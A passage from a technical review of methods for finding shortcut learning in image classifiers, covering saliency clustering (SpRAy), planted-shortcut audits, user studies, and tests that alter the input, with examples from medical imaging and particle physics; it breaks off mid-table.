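where the first sum runs over clusters and the second over maps, each compared with its own cluster's average. In the six-map example with one link, "between" is 1.46 and "within" is 0.26, a ratio of about 5.7. With several eigenvectors, the program finds the directions in which the clusters separate best. The average over all the clusterings is the class's separability score, τ, and the auditor starts reading with the highest-scoring classes.

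Anders and colleagues tested the score on handwritten digits with a planted shortcut. They made ten versions of the data, one per digit, and coloured 20% of that digit's examples in each. They trained a network on each version and tested it on digits that were all in that colour.

The score τ was high for six of the ten networks. Five of these had an accuracy below 30% on the coloured digits, so they had learned the shortcut. The colour affected the sixth, for the digit 1, much less. The network for the digit 8 often labelled coloured digits as 8, yet its τ was close to zero, so SpRAy missed at least one planted shortcut that a network was using.

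On ImageNet, the researchers examined the saliency maps of the 20 classes with the highest scores, the 20 with the lowest and 63 chosen at random, and judged for themselves which classes had a suspicious cue. Among the top 20, a higher score was a good sign that a class had one. In the other two sets, the ranking predicted this little better than chance. Even some of the lowest-scoring classes had a suspicious cue, so a low score doesn't show that a class is free of them.

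The clusters revealed cues such as a watermark on pictures of garbage trucks, Chinese characters across pictures of cartons, and the heads of mannequins wearing stoles. A cue can form a clear cluster and still have little effect on the classifier. Adding the garbage-truck watermark to every validation image lowered accuracy only slightly.

LRP can also stop at a hidden layer and score every position in each of that layer's feature maps. This can separate cues that overlap in the image, such as a zebra's stripes and its outline, if different feature maps respond to them.

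Anders and colleagues give a related reason for using deeper layers. These layers represent a concept similarly however it appears in the picture, so a complex cue can form a cluster there even if the saliency maps seldom highlight the same pixels for it. The clusters separated best at the input for "laptop" and "mountain bike", where the suspicious cues were near-identical product images and a grey border with a watermark, but at the fourth layer for "swimming trunks".

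They left out each of the 32 "swimming trunks" clusters in turn and recomputed τ to find out which mattered most. The two most distinct clusters showed ordinary swimming trunks. The third showed bare male torsos, which often appear with swimming trunks but should not be used to identify them. *Reveal to Revise* (2023) also groups hidden-layer scores and uses the groups to label images for later correction.

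### Brain scans

Researchers have since used SpRAy on networks that detect Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. Before training, researchers often remove the skull and other non-brain tissue from the scans, a step called skull-stripping. In *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification*, Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025) asked whether this step changes what a network learns.

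They took 990 scans of 159 patients and 990 scans of 201 healthy people of similar age and sex, all from ADNI, a widely used American collection. They prepared eight versions of each scan, with or without the skull, and either in the original grey values or in pure black and white at one of three brightness thresholds. A black-and-white scan keeps the shape of the brain but loses the tissue texture. They trained the same small network up to 30 times on each version, and also tested the networks on scans from their own hospital in Graz.

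| Version of the scan | Accuracy on ADNI | Accuracy in Graz |
|---|---|---|
| With skull, grey values | 71.1% | 72.3% |
| Without skull, grey values | 81.6% | 72.9% |
| With skull, black and white (middle threshold) | 72.7% | 51.9% |
| Without skull, black and white (middle threshold) | 79.6% | 52.2% |

On ADNI, skull-stripping raised accuracy by about ten percentage points. Removing the grey values afterwards lowered it only slightly, with the three black-and-white versions without a skull scoring between 78% and 82%. The saliency maps of the networks trained on skull-stripped images highlighted the edge of the brain. Tinauer and colleagues conclude that the networks relied mainly on the brain's volume and outline, which skull-stripping makes much sharper.

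This is more worrying because the gain from skull-stripping almost disappeared on the Graz data. Tinauer and colleagues found that skull-stripping had shifted the measured brain volumes in Graz relative to ADNI, and suggest this shift as a cause. It can't be the whole explanation, since the black-and-white network whose input included the skull also fell to chance level.

It is debatable whether the outline is a shortcut. Alzheimer's disease shrinks the brain, and doctors use brain volume as a marker. A bright edge in the map could mean that the network is measuring this shrinkage, which is a real sign of the disease, although perhaps not the one its designers wanted. It could also mean that the network is responding to the way a particular program trims the brain's edge, which would be a shortcut.

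Most of this evidence comes from comparing the eight versions, and SpRAy added less. The maps fell into groups that matched the diagnosis for only one version, the black-and-white scans with the skull and the highest threshold. One of those groups highlighted parts of the skull, an unexpected basis for diagnosing Alzheimer's disease. The team also grouped the maps of misclassified scans separately. For the skull-stripped grey scans, the maps of healthy people the network had labelled as patients formed two groups, one with high scores in the temporal lobe and the other with high scores around the brain's fluid-filled chambers.

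SpRAy contributed more to a second study by the same team, *Identifying Alzheimer's Disease Prediction Strategies of Convolutional Neural Network Classifiers* (Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues, 2025). The study compared three networks using 226 scans from Alzheimer's patients and 226 from healthy people. The scans reflect the amount of iron in the brain, which often rises in the basal ganglia of Alzheimer's patients. The first network, trained on whole scans, reached 64.2% accuracy. The second, trained on skull-stripped scans, reached 77.0%. The third, trained on whole scans with a penalty for placing relevance outside the brain, reached 75.9%.

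The second and third networks were about equally accurate, but their maps grouped differently. The researchers ran SpRAy on the original maps and again after warping each map to fit a standard brain. After warping, the third network's maps formed one group entirely from patients and another mostly from healthy people, and both highlighted the basal ganglia. The second network's original maps seemed to group by the shape and size of the brain, but these groups merged after warping, so an auditor who looked only at the warped maps would have missed them.

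The researchers take the third network's groups as a sign that it learned more meaningful features. This is plausible because iron would be expected in the basal ganglia, but a shortcut could also produce groups that match the diagnosis. The third network's training also rewarded relevance inside the brain, so its maps are a less independent check. Anders and colleagues note that someone could manipulate a network's maps almost at will without changing its predictions.

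### Named regions instead of positions

SpRAy compares maps position by position, so it can split one cue into several groups, as it did with the horse tag. Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, propose to sort saliency by the name of the object it falls on. A separate network divides each picture into named regions, such as eyes, mane and hooves. For each region *M* with *Z* pixels, the program computes the average saliency,

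*a*(*M*) = (1/*Z*) Σ *A*(x,y),

where *A*(x,y) is the saliency of a pixel and the sum runs over the region. It then drops the sign and ranks the regions within the picture. Hinns and Martens call the result a Segment Attribution Table. Averaging these tables over many pictures shows which kinds of region matter most, wherever they appear.

A region's average saliency can count pictures without the region as zero or leave them out. Leaving them out suits rare cues better, because a watermark on 2% of the pictures would otherwise have an average close to zero.

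They tested the method on photographs of horses and zebras. They watermarked a different share of the zebra pictures in each training set, each time placing the watermark in a random corner and varying its text. SpRAy would probably have split this cue into four groups, one for each corner. They computed the tables on test pictures that all had a watermark.

The tables clearly showed the watermark's influence once it was on about 15% of the zebra training pictures. Its effect on accuracy became clear only at higher percentages. At 25%, accuracy on watermarked and clean test pictures differed by only 3.6 percentage points, though the watermark already had an average rank of 2.3 among twelve regions. At the highest percentage, the difference was 50 points, because the network classified every picture with a watermark as a zebra and every other picture as a horse.

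However, Hinns and Martens had themselves replaced "neck" with "watermark" on the list of regions. The experiment shows that a table can measure a cue somebody already suspects, but not that it would find an unsuspected one. The segmentation network can also work without a list, but it would then have to recognise a shortcut as a separate object. It might do that for a watermark, but it is unlikely to have a label for a strip of repeated border pixels or a slight change in stain.

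A single table is also hard to interpret, because the size of the scores depends on the saliency method and the data. Comparing two networks' scores is easier. In another experiment, Hinns and Martens compared two networks that recognise actions such as climbing and diving. They trained one on pictures in which each action had its typical background, and the other on a more varied set. The second network gave more weight to the person and generally less to rock and water.

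### Shortcuts that form no cluster

None of these methods can distinguish a shortcut from an intended cue. A person had to look at the swimming-trunks clusters to notice that the torsos, not the trunks, were the problem. People can also disagree about what counts as a shortcut. A hurdle is not part of a horse, but someone who only wants to find show-jumping photographs might be happy for a classifier to use it.

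SpRAy also depends on differences between maps, so a shortcut present in every image may not form a group of its own. If the agency had tagged every horse picture in the same corner, every map for the classifier that relies on the tag would highlight that corner. The maps would form one dense group, with an eigengap after the first eigenvalue, but a network that always used the horse could produce the same eigengap.

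Lapuschkin and colleagues' older model relied on the water in almost every boat picture, and it often counted the boats themselves as evidence against the class. SpRAy found only one or two weakly separated subgroups beside the main one, and the main group relied on water too. The problem was obvious in the average of all the boat maps, which was brightest along the bottom of the picture. Even a handful of randomly chosen maps would have shown it, so an auditor should look at some of those as well as the clusters.

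## How often these checks find a shortcut nobody suspected

Auditors found the copyright tag on the horse images and the sky-blue border on the aeroplane images, but a list of successes can't show how many shortcuts they have missed. Measuring that requires a network with a shortcut that researchers know about and the auditor doesn't, which researchers can arrange by planting the shortcut themselves.

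### Planting a shortcut

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) ran the main experiment of this kind in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained networks to sort hand X-rays into five stages of bone age, grade knee X-rays for arthritis and classify photographs of ten dog breeds. They added a signal to the training images of one class, either a small hospital tag reading "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background. On the hand X-rays, the signal marked the class "pre-puberty".

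Training on marked images doesn't guarantee that a network uses the mark, so they measured its reliance directly. They took unmarked images that the network did not assign to the marked class, added the mark and ran the network again:

spurious score = number of images that switch to the marked class / number of images tested.

If 900 of 1,000 such hand X-rays switch to "pre-puberty" when someone pastes in the tag, the score is 0.9. Adebayo and colleagues called a network spurious if it scored above 0.85, and normal if it scored below 0.1 for every class and all three signals. Their results therefore concern networks that depend almost completely on the shortcut. A shortcut with a weaker effect, such as the aeroplane border, is probably harder to find.

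They made saliency maps with four methods and compared them using SSIM, a measure of visual similarity that equals 1 for identical pictures. By their rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and anything above 0.75 is high. They defined three measures:

- **Known signal:** how closely a spurious network's maps of marked images match an ideal map that highlights only the signal. A high value is good.
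- **Cause for concern:** how closely a spurious network's maps of clean images match a normal network's. If the value is high, an auditor who has only clean images will see nothing unusual.
- **False alarm:** how closely a normal network's maps of marked images match a spurious network's. A second version compares the normal network's maps with the ideal map. High values mean that the maps could make a normal network look spurious.

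Each cell below gives the values for hands, knees and dogs, in that order. The results for stripes were similar to those for the tag.

| Signal and measure | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, known signal | 0.65, 0.51, 0.71 | 0.66, 0.49, 0.76 | 0.67, 0.47, 0.79 | 0.81, 0.76, 0.88 |
| Tag, cause for concern | 0.37, 0.32, 0.42 | 0.39, 0.33, 0.41 | 0.35, 0.35, 0.39 | 0.75, 0.66, 0.64 |
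| Tag, false alarm | 0.51, 0.46, 0.59 | 0.55, 0.47, 0.64 | 0.53, 0.45, 0.68 | 0.68, 0.69, 0.73 |
| Tag, false alarm (ideal map) | 0.56, 0.42, 0.76 | 0.53, 0.48, 0.73 | 0.46, 0.41, 0.77 | 0.61, 0.63, 0.81 |
| Blur, known signal | 0.21, 0.13, 0.29 | 0.20, 0.18, 0.30 | 0.19, 0.17, 0.31 | 0.13, 0.31, 0.35 |
| Blur, cause for concern | 0.28, 0.23, 0.38 | 0.29, 0.22, 0.33 | 0.24, 0.27, 0.35 | 0.64, 0.67, 0.71 |
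| Blur, false alarm | 0.48, 0.36, 0.55 | 0.49, 0.38, 0.56 | 0.47, 0.33, 0.47 | 0.51, 0.58, 0.73 |

### Known shortcuts and false alarms

When a network that relies on a tag receives a tagged image, its maps mostly highlight the tag, with similarities to the ideal map between 0.47 and 0.88. When the shortcut is a blur, the similarities are only 0.13 to 0.35, so the maps fail even if the auditor knows what to look for. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that maps can confirm a visible shortcut if the auditor already suspects it. The auditor has to compute the maps on images that contain the suspected cue, using the score for the class that the cue predicts.

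The paper's table weakens that conclusion, because normal networks' maps highlight the tag too. On the dog photographs, gradient maps match the ideal map slightly better for normal networks (0.76) than for spurious ones (0.71). For the other three methods, spurious networks score higher, but by at most 0.07. A highlighted tag on a dog photograph is therefore almost no evidence that the network uses the tag. The gap is wider for hand X-rays, where integrated gradients score 0.67 for spurious networks and 0.46 for normal ones.

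Guided backpropagation is the best method for detecting a known tag, but it is also the worst for false alarms on nearly every measure. This fits its failure in the weight-scrambling test, which left its outlines unchanged.

Adebayo and colleagues identified the networks that relied on a spurious signal by pasting the signal into images and counting how many predictions changed, rather than by using saliency maps. An auditor who suspects a particular tag can do the same.

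### Unknown shortcuts

An auditor who doesn't know about the tag may have only untagged images. Except with guided backpropagation, the spurious and normal networks' maps of these images did look different, because the cause-for-concern values for the tag are 0.32 to 0.42, which is weak similarity by Adebayo and colleagues' own rule. They nevertheless interpret their cause-for-concern values as showing that the maps would not alert this auditor.

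A difference between maps may not indicate a shortcut, though, because two normal networks trained from different random seeds might also produce maps that look quite different. None of the three measures compares two normal networks. In practice, the auditor also has only one network, with no normal version to compare it with.

A shortcut in a fixed place can show up in saliency maps even on clean images. Birchfield trained a network on pictures with a planted marker. On marked pictures, the peak of the saliency map fell on the marker 96% of the time, and the peak of the Grad-CAM map always did. On clean pictures, the saliency peak still fell on the marker's usual place 56% of the time, and the Grad-CAM peak did so 92% of the time. Someone who saw many maps highlight the same empty spot would have good reason to investigate, even if they didn't suspect a shortcut.

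This probably would not work for a cue that moves around. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), the planted shortcut was a red patch in a task with sheep and cows. The network mistook one sheep without a patch for a cow, and Grad-CAM could not highlight the patch because it was not in the picture. A method that traces a prediction back to the training images that influenced it most did lead to the patch. This one example suggests looking at training images as well as saliency maps when an error makes no sense.

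### The blinded study

The similarity measures can't show what a person would notice, so Adebayo and colleagues also recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. They randomly split the participants into two groups and told only one about possible shortcuts. Participants then rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely), and gave a reason.

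One group of participants saw only the network's predictions, another saw SmoothGrad maps, a third saw the training images that had most influenced a prediction, and a fourth saw results from TCAV. TCAV measures how strongly a class score depends on a concept the user chooses. Someone first collects pictures of the concept, and a program finds the direction among the network's internal values that separates them from other pictures. The program then measures how a step in that direction changes the class score.

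| Median rating | Normal, no warning | Normal, warning | Spurious, no warning | Spurious, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

No group clearly rejected the spurious network without a warning, and only the TCAV group did with one. TCAV has an advantage here because it can test for a shortcut only after somebody has named it as a concept. When Adebayo and colleagues compared only the ordinary concepts, such as parts of the hand, the results for spurious and normal networks were indistinguishable.

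The explanations had some effect. Unwarned participants who saw any of the three explanation types gave the spurious network a median rating of 3, compared with 4 for those who saw only predictions. SmoothGrad users also rated it a point lower than the normal network, with or without a warning. They may have sensed that something was wrong, but a rating of 3 would not stop anyone from deploying the network.

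The question is a weak measure of whether participants noticed the shortcut. *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) reports pilot studies in which people considered a network fit for deployment even when they knew it was biased. A participant who noticed the shortcut might still have answered 4, so the medians don't show how many people noticed it.

### A classifier that reads the explanations

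People could miss a shortcut because the explanations contain no trace of it, or because they don't recognise the trace. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, separated these possibilities by replacing the person with a classifier. They used two datasets of simple computer-generated shapes, dSprites and 3dshapes, and added a small square, a stripe or image-wide random noise as the shortcut.

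For each signal, they trained 100 spurious and 100 normal networks. They then trained a separate classifier to identify, from a single explanation, which kind of network had produced it. They used explanations from 70 networks of each kind for training and the other 30 for testing. The classifier's accuracy is the Explainer Divergence Score, and guessing would score 0.5.

They started from information theory. When the two kinds of network are equally common, the classifier's average loss, in bits, can't be lower than

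1 − JS,

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of explanations. JS is 0 if spurious and normal networks produce the same distribution of explanations, and 1 if the two distributions never overlap. A perfectly trained classifier would reach this limit, but theirs often did not, so they reported accuracy instead.

| Collection and signal | Integrated gradients, all images | Integrated gradients, clean images of unmarked classes | Influential training images, all images | Extracted concepts, all images |
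|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, square | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| dSprites, stripe | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| dSprites, noise | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| 3dshapes, square | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| 3dshapes, stripe | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| 3dshapes, noise | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.57 |

The surprising scores are in the second column. On 3dshapes, the classifier was almost always right about these images, even though they contain no signal and don't belong to the class it predicts. Cardozo and colleagues could see nothing suspicious in the maps for these images.

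It isn't clear what the classifier detected. Cardozo and colleagues also made ideal maps by hand, which highlighted exactly what each kind of network should use. On clean images of unmarked classes, these maps gave a score of only 0.49, because both kinds of network should use the shape there. The real maps therefore contained information that a perfect map would not. Cardozo and colleagues suggest that learning a shortcut changes how a network extracts features even for unrelated classes. The classifier could also have detected a by-product of the two training procedures, although the scores held up when Cardozo and colleagues varied the network design and the optimiser.

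The two studies' main results don't conflict. Adebayo and colleagues found that people rarely act on the explanations, and Cardozo and colleagues found that a program can extract information from them. But the program was trained on labelled explanations of 140 networks, half of which used the shortcut it later had to detect. The shortcut was unknown only in the sense that the program was given no description of it. An auditor has one network and no labelled examples to train on.

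They do disagree about the similarity measures, and Cardozo and colleagues have the better argument. In their test, maps of pure noise scored 0.965 for known signal and 0.996 for the other two measures, almost the same as the ideal maps. With their own method, the noise maps scored 0.51. Similarity values mean little without the scores of useless maps for comparison.

### Other tests with people

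Sixt and colleagues tested whether explanations work better than simply looking at pictures. They invented two animals made of blocks, which differ in the position of their legs, and trained a network that also relied somewhat on colour. In their main study, 240 people saw one of three displays:

- a grid of 50 pictures sorted by the network's output;
- counterfactuals, pictures that a program alters step by step to change the network's answer;
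- highlighted concepts that a program had found in the network.

Participants then judged whether each of five attributes was relevant to the network. After exclusions, 192 sets of answers remained.

| Correct answers | Sorted grid | Counterfactuals | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five attributes | 81% | 85% | 32% |
| Colour (relevant) | 59% | 82% | 32% |
| Background (irrelevant) | 96% | 79% | 19% |

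Guessing would score 50%. Overall, the counterfactuals were not significantly better than the grid, which requires no explanation method. The counterfactuals helped people find the colour cue but increased false alarms about the background from 4% to 21%, because the altered pictures also had slightly different backgrounds.

Many participants expected a hypothesis to fit every picture, so they dismissed colour when they saw a blue example of each animal. Most of those who reasoned this way missed the cue, even though colour was on the list of questions and they didn't have to think of it themselves. Auditors could easily dismiss a real shortcut for the same reason, since it may hold in only some of the images.

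In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021), an experiment with 1,150 people, those who saw uninformative saliency maps were worse at predicting a classifier's decisions than those who saw no maps.

Noticing a strange highlight may not be enough either. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a randomised study in which clinicians diagnosed patients with the help of deliberately biased models. The models made the clinicians less accurate, and explanations that highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density, did not help them recover that accuracy. According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians received explanations.

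More recent studies mostly address other questions, and none of those described here repeats the comparison of warned and unwarned people looking at a network with a planted shortcut. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students rated whether maps were sufficient and whether they trusted the classification. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), participants looked for shortcuts, but the instructions told them beforehand that the models had some and gave wolves and snow as an example. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rated only eight studies as having a low risk of bias. In one of them, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy unaided, 87.7% with AI predictions and 88.5% when they also saw SmoothGrad maps, but the last increase was not statistically significant.

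### Reading shortcuts from the weights

If people don't think of the right shortcut, a program might suggest candidates. Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings*, developed a method called BEE, which they presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference. It uses a model such as CLIP, which computes feature vectors for both pictures and phrases in the same space, so a program can measure how close a class is to any phrase. BEE works in four steps:

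1. Set each class's starting weights to the vector for its name. The weights for "fire truck" start at the vector for those words.
2. Train this single linear layer on the feature vectors of the training pictures. The weights drift towards whatever predicts the class, including shortcuts.
3. Have one program write captions for the pictures and another extract phrases from them. Remove every phrase that is related to a class.
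4. Score the remaining phrases against each class and keep the highest.

Write *w*(k) for the trained weights of class k and *m*(c) for the vector of phrase c. The score is

*w*(k) · *m*(c) − min *w*(j) · *m*(c),

where the minimum runs over all classes j. A phrase scores high if it is close to one class and far from at least one other. To choose a cut-off, BEE sorts and smooths the scores, draws a straight line from the first to the last, and cuts where the scores fall furthest below it.

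Many other methods look for patterns in a network's errors, so they need counterexamples, such as pictures of firefighters without a fire truck. BEE examines the weights instead, so it doesn't need counterexamples. In principle it could find the agency's tag even if every horse picture had one, provided that the captions mentioned the tag.

On ImageNet, BEE listed "firemen" as a shortcut for "fire truck". Păduraru and colleagues tested this with 1,000 generated pictures of a peafowl, all of which the network classified correctly. When they used 1,000 pictures that also showed firefighters, it classified 5.3% correctly and labeled 93.4% "fire truck". Networks trained without CLIP were also affected, with a ResNet-50's accuracy falling from 100% to 30.1%. This suggests that the shortcut comes from ImageNet itself.

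In a less clear example, adding shrimp and pasta to pictures of a Bernese mountain dog lowered accuracy from 99.8% to 10.6%, but the class the shortcut was expected to trigger, "American lobster", made up only 37.2% of the answers. About half the answers were other classes, perhaps because the dog was no longer the main subject. Adding an unrelated object instead would have shown how much accuracy falls for that reason alone. Păduraru and colleagues report three such cases in detail, so their results don't show what share of the entries in BEE's long lists are real shortcuts.

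They also tested BEE on data with a known shortcut and no counterexamples. In one collection, they kept only land birds on land and waterbirds on water. They then penalised the classifier for favouring the phrases BEE had listed. Accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background rose from 43.2% to 57.9%, compared with 46.6% when they used random phrases. In a similar test with photographs of faces, it rose only from 9.6% to 10.4%.

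BEE can suggest only what a caption mentions, so it would probably miss cues that have no obvious name, as would Hinns and Martens' approach of using named regions.

### Removing one token at a time

Kang, Anzaku and colleagues take a different approach in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (TMLR, April 2026). A vision transformer cuts a picture into patches, usually 196, and turns each into a list of numbers called a token. They remove one token at a time and record how far the network's confidence in the correct class falls. This resembles an occlusion test, but nobody has to choose what to fill the gap with, because a transformer can process a picture with a token missing.

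The method then compares the tokens with a box that a person has drawn around the object. The main score is

M-TSI = largest influence outside the box / largest influence inside the box.

A score above 1 means something outside the box matters more than anything inside it, which the paper treats as a sign of a shortcut. A second version, A-TSI, uses averages instead of maxima.

Kang and colleagues calculated these scores for three transformers on 38,775 ImageNet pictures. For the transformer trained in the standard way, M-TSI averaged 0.64 on pictures that all three classified correctly and 0.94 on the rest. Among the pictures with high scores, they found some with watermarks that influenced the classification. On mammograms, they found cases where networks gave weight to fat tissue in the chest, outside the breast.

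But many high scores have other causes. The standard network's highest class average on correctly classified pictures was 4.99, for "space bar", where the box covers one key and leaves out the rest of the keyboard. Kang and colleagues looked at several hundred high-scoring pictures and also found badly drawn boxes and objects that filled a single token.

Small boxes also raise the score for a purely statistical reason. If every token's influence were random noise, the largest of the 196 values would fall outside a ten-token box 95% of the time. Kang and colleagues say that M-TSI detects shortcuts more effectively when objects are small, but this statistical effect could also produce higher scores for small objects.

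The method also misses any shortcut inside the box, such as a stain or a skin texture. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not validated the scores against known shortcuts. Planting a tag would allow such a test. Without that test, the method's rates of misses and false alarms are unknown.

### The combination nobody has tested

All these experiments test saliency maps or other explanations on their own. No published study appears to have measured how often an auditor finds an unsuspected shortcut by using an embedding plot and saliency maps together.

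*ShortKit-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) comes close to measuring how often these checks find an unsuspected shortcut. The software includes more than 20 detectors, among them SpRAy, a comparison based on Grad-CAM and several analyses of feature vectors. But the benchmark covers only the 13 that can run on feature vectors alone, which excludes Grad-CAM. On synthetic data with no shortcut, three of the detectors always reported one. Requiring at least 7 of 12 detectors to agree removed these false alarms. The detectors need someone to specify an attribute, such as sex, age or race, so the benchmark doesn't test whether they find a cue nobody has recorded. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) also starts from known attributes.

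An embedding plot might help with the background blur, which the maps missed, because a plot doesn't depend on where a cue is. If blurred and sharp pictures of the same breed formed separate clusters, an auditor who opened a few from each could notice the difference. But if every picture of the breed had a blurred background, they would form a single cluster and the plot would look normal. To measure the benefit, researchers could repeat the blinded study with four groups, showing them predictions only, the plot, the maps, or both, and ask each participant what the network relies on.

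## Testing a suspected cue by changing the input

An auditor who suspects that a classifier relies on a cue can change that cue in the input and see whether the predictions change. Embedding plots and saliency maps can help the auditor choose what to change, but networks that rely on quite different cues can produce the same plot or map. The auditor can often distinguish such networks by changing the input.

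Researchers often draw conclusions from a saliency map without testing them. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* examined 46 claims that 11 papers had based on saliency maps of game-playing programs. The researchers gave further evidence for only three of the claims, and they had changed something in the game's image for only two of those.

The survey also includes some of the missing tests. In Breakout, the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball, and saliency maps highlight the tunnel that opens up. A popular explanation is that the program has learned to aim at tunnels. If so, moving the bricks sideways should move the highlight with the tunnel and leave it about as strong. Instead, the highlight weakened when the bricks moved left and strengthened when they moved right.

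In Amidar, a maze game, the saliency maps often highlighted the score display as strongly as the player's figure. The researchers altered the displayed score in four ways, such as freezing it or replacing it with random numbers. The program did worse, by an amount that depended on the alteration, so it was using the display. But the display's saliency stayed much the same across the alterations, so the maps alone would not have shown which ones hurt performance most.

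### Running the test

For a classifier, the test has five steps:

1. Name the cue precisely enough that someone else could add or remove it. "The agency's tag in the corner" is precise enough, but "the background" is not.
2. Change only that cue. Cropping off the strip with the tag might also remove the horse's hooves. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* uses the term "fat-hand" for interventions that accidentally change something else that matters.
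3. Write down the expected effect, including how large it must be to count.
4. Measure the effect on many inputs drawn at random.
5. Make a control change of the same size that leaves the cue alone, and compare.

Suppose an auditor pastes the tag into 500 pictures without horses, and the network's label changes to "horse" for 460 of them. A different logo of the same size, in the same corner, changes only 15. The tag's own design accounts for the other 445, or 89% of the pictures. If the logo had changed 430, the network would be responding to almost any text in that corner, which is also a shortcut but a broader one. The spurious score from the planted-shortcut experiments is the share of pictures that change when the tag is added, 0.92 here, and it doesn't include the control logo.

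Adding a cue tests whether it is enough to produce the answer, and removing it tests whether it is necessary. The results can differ. The invented classifier uses the horse's shape when the tag is missing, so removing the tag from a horse picture would hardly affect it, but adding the tag to a picture of something else would always produce a wrong answer.

### The horse tag and the aeroplane border

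After saliency maps had drawn attention to the copyright tag on the horse pictures, Lapuschkin and colleagues tried both removing the tag and adding it. When they edited it out of a horse photograph, the older Fisher vector model no longer recognised the horse. The deep network's output barely changed, which suggests that the edit had not damaged the image of the horse. They then placed a sports car on a green meadow. The older model correctly found no horse, but it classified the picture as a horse once they added the tag. Grass is a likely background for a horse, so the meadow also tested whether the background alone would change the classification, and it did not.

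A few edited pictures can show that the tag sometimes decides the answer, but not how often. To find out, Lapuschkin and colleagues split the horse pictures in the test set into those with a tag and those without. The older model recognized a considerably larger share of the horses in the tagged pictures than in the untagged ones, while the tag made little difference to the network's results.

Their test of the aeroplane border was more systematic, because they averaged the effects of five alternatives to the usual padding over all the aeroplane pictures and, separately, over all the others.

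On aeroplane pictures, random noise lowered the aeroplane score most, followed by strips in a random plain colour, then cropping, then sky-blue strips. This order supports the suspicion better than a single drop would, because noise might lower the score just by making the picture look strange. Strangeness also would not explain why sky-blue strips raised the aeroplane score of pictures without aeroplanes.

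The researchers then split those other pictures by shape. Plain strips at the top and bottom of about 3,800 landscape pictures had a larger effect than plain strips at the sides of about 900 portrait ones. The saliency maps had also highlighted the top and bottom edges.

### Changing what a physics network receives

In *CNNs for enhanced background discrimination in DSNB searches in large-scale water-Gd detectors* (2021), Maksimović, Nieslony and Wurm simulated a water tank like Japan's Super-Kamiokande, which could detect faint neutrinos from past supernovae. Light sensors line the tank's walls. A signal event produces one strong ring of light, while the main background usually produces several weak ones. Their neural network receives two pictures of each event, one showing how much light each sensor recorded and the other showing when the first light arrived. It keeps 98% of the signal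 and lets through 4.1% of the background.

The team tried to remove two shortcuts before training. They divided each light picture by its brightest value so that the network could not rely on the total energy. They also fixed the time window at 270 nanoseconds, because early trials had shown that the network could otherwise classify events by dark noise, the signal sensors record when no light reaches them.

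The first change may not have removed the energy cue completely. More sensors light up in more energetic events, and dividing by the brightest value leaves their number unchanged. The network's accuracy still varied with energy, rising for signal and falling for background. Maksimović and colleagues attribute this to background events with a single strong ring, which are more common at high energies. They add that a network using energy would show the opposite trend. That seems backwards. In their simulations, signal makes up a growing share of events as energy rises, so a network that treated high energy as evidence of signal would produce the trend they saw. Training on signal and background events with matching energies would test this.

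They also gave the trained network one picture at a time and left the other blank. It did as well as before with only the time picture, but significantly worse with only the light picture. When they trained two new networks, each on one kind of picture, both performed about as well as the original, so the first result doesn't show that timing matters more. Both pictures show which sensors detected anything, and the team concluded that this pattern matters much more than the exact times or amounts of light.

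The new networks show what information each picture contains, but only the blanking test examined the original network. It performed just as well without the light picture, so it did not need that picture. It performed poorly without the time picture, perhaps because it had been getting the pattern of sensors from that picture, or perhaps because it had never received a blank one in training. Unfamiliar edits tend to make a network perform worse, so unchanged performance is usually easier to interpret than a drop.

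For a final measurement, Aurisano and Whitehead rely on varied simulations, which avoid blank patches and pasted objects. A physicist might lower the detector's assumed light output by 5%, simulate all the events again and classify them with the same network. If the share of electron neutrinos selected fell from 50% to 49.5%, the assumption would matter little, but if it fell to 40%, the measurement would depend heavily on knowing the light output accurately. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* similarly changes the state of the game and uses the game to render the new image.

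Synthetic inputs can also isolate a single property. In *Application and interpretation of deep learning for identifying pre-emergence magnetic-field patterns*, Dhuri, Hanasoge and colleagues (2020) trained a network to recognise places on the Sun where a sunspot region is about to appear. They then gave it artificial maps of the magnetic field and found that its output depended on the size of the magnetic regions and was highest for small, intense ones.

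### What a test on real data adds

Physicists can vary a simulation only in ways they have thought of. In *Machine Learning Methods for Track Classification in the AT-TPC*, Kuchera, Ramanujan and colleagues (2018) wanted to find events in the argon-46 experiment at Michigan State University in which an argon nucleus had scattered off a proton, whose track curls into a spiral in the detector's magnetic field. The team could simulate protons and carbon nuclei, but had to use random noise for everything else.

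They took a network trained on ImageNet photographs and trained it further on either simulated events or real events that they had labelled by hand. Precision is the share of selected events that are protons, and recall is the share of protons that the network selects.

| Further training | Test | Precision | Recall | F1 |
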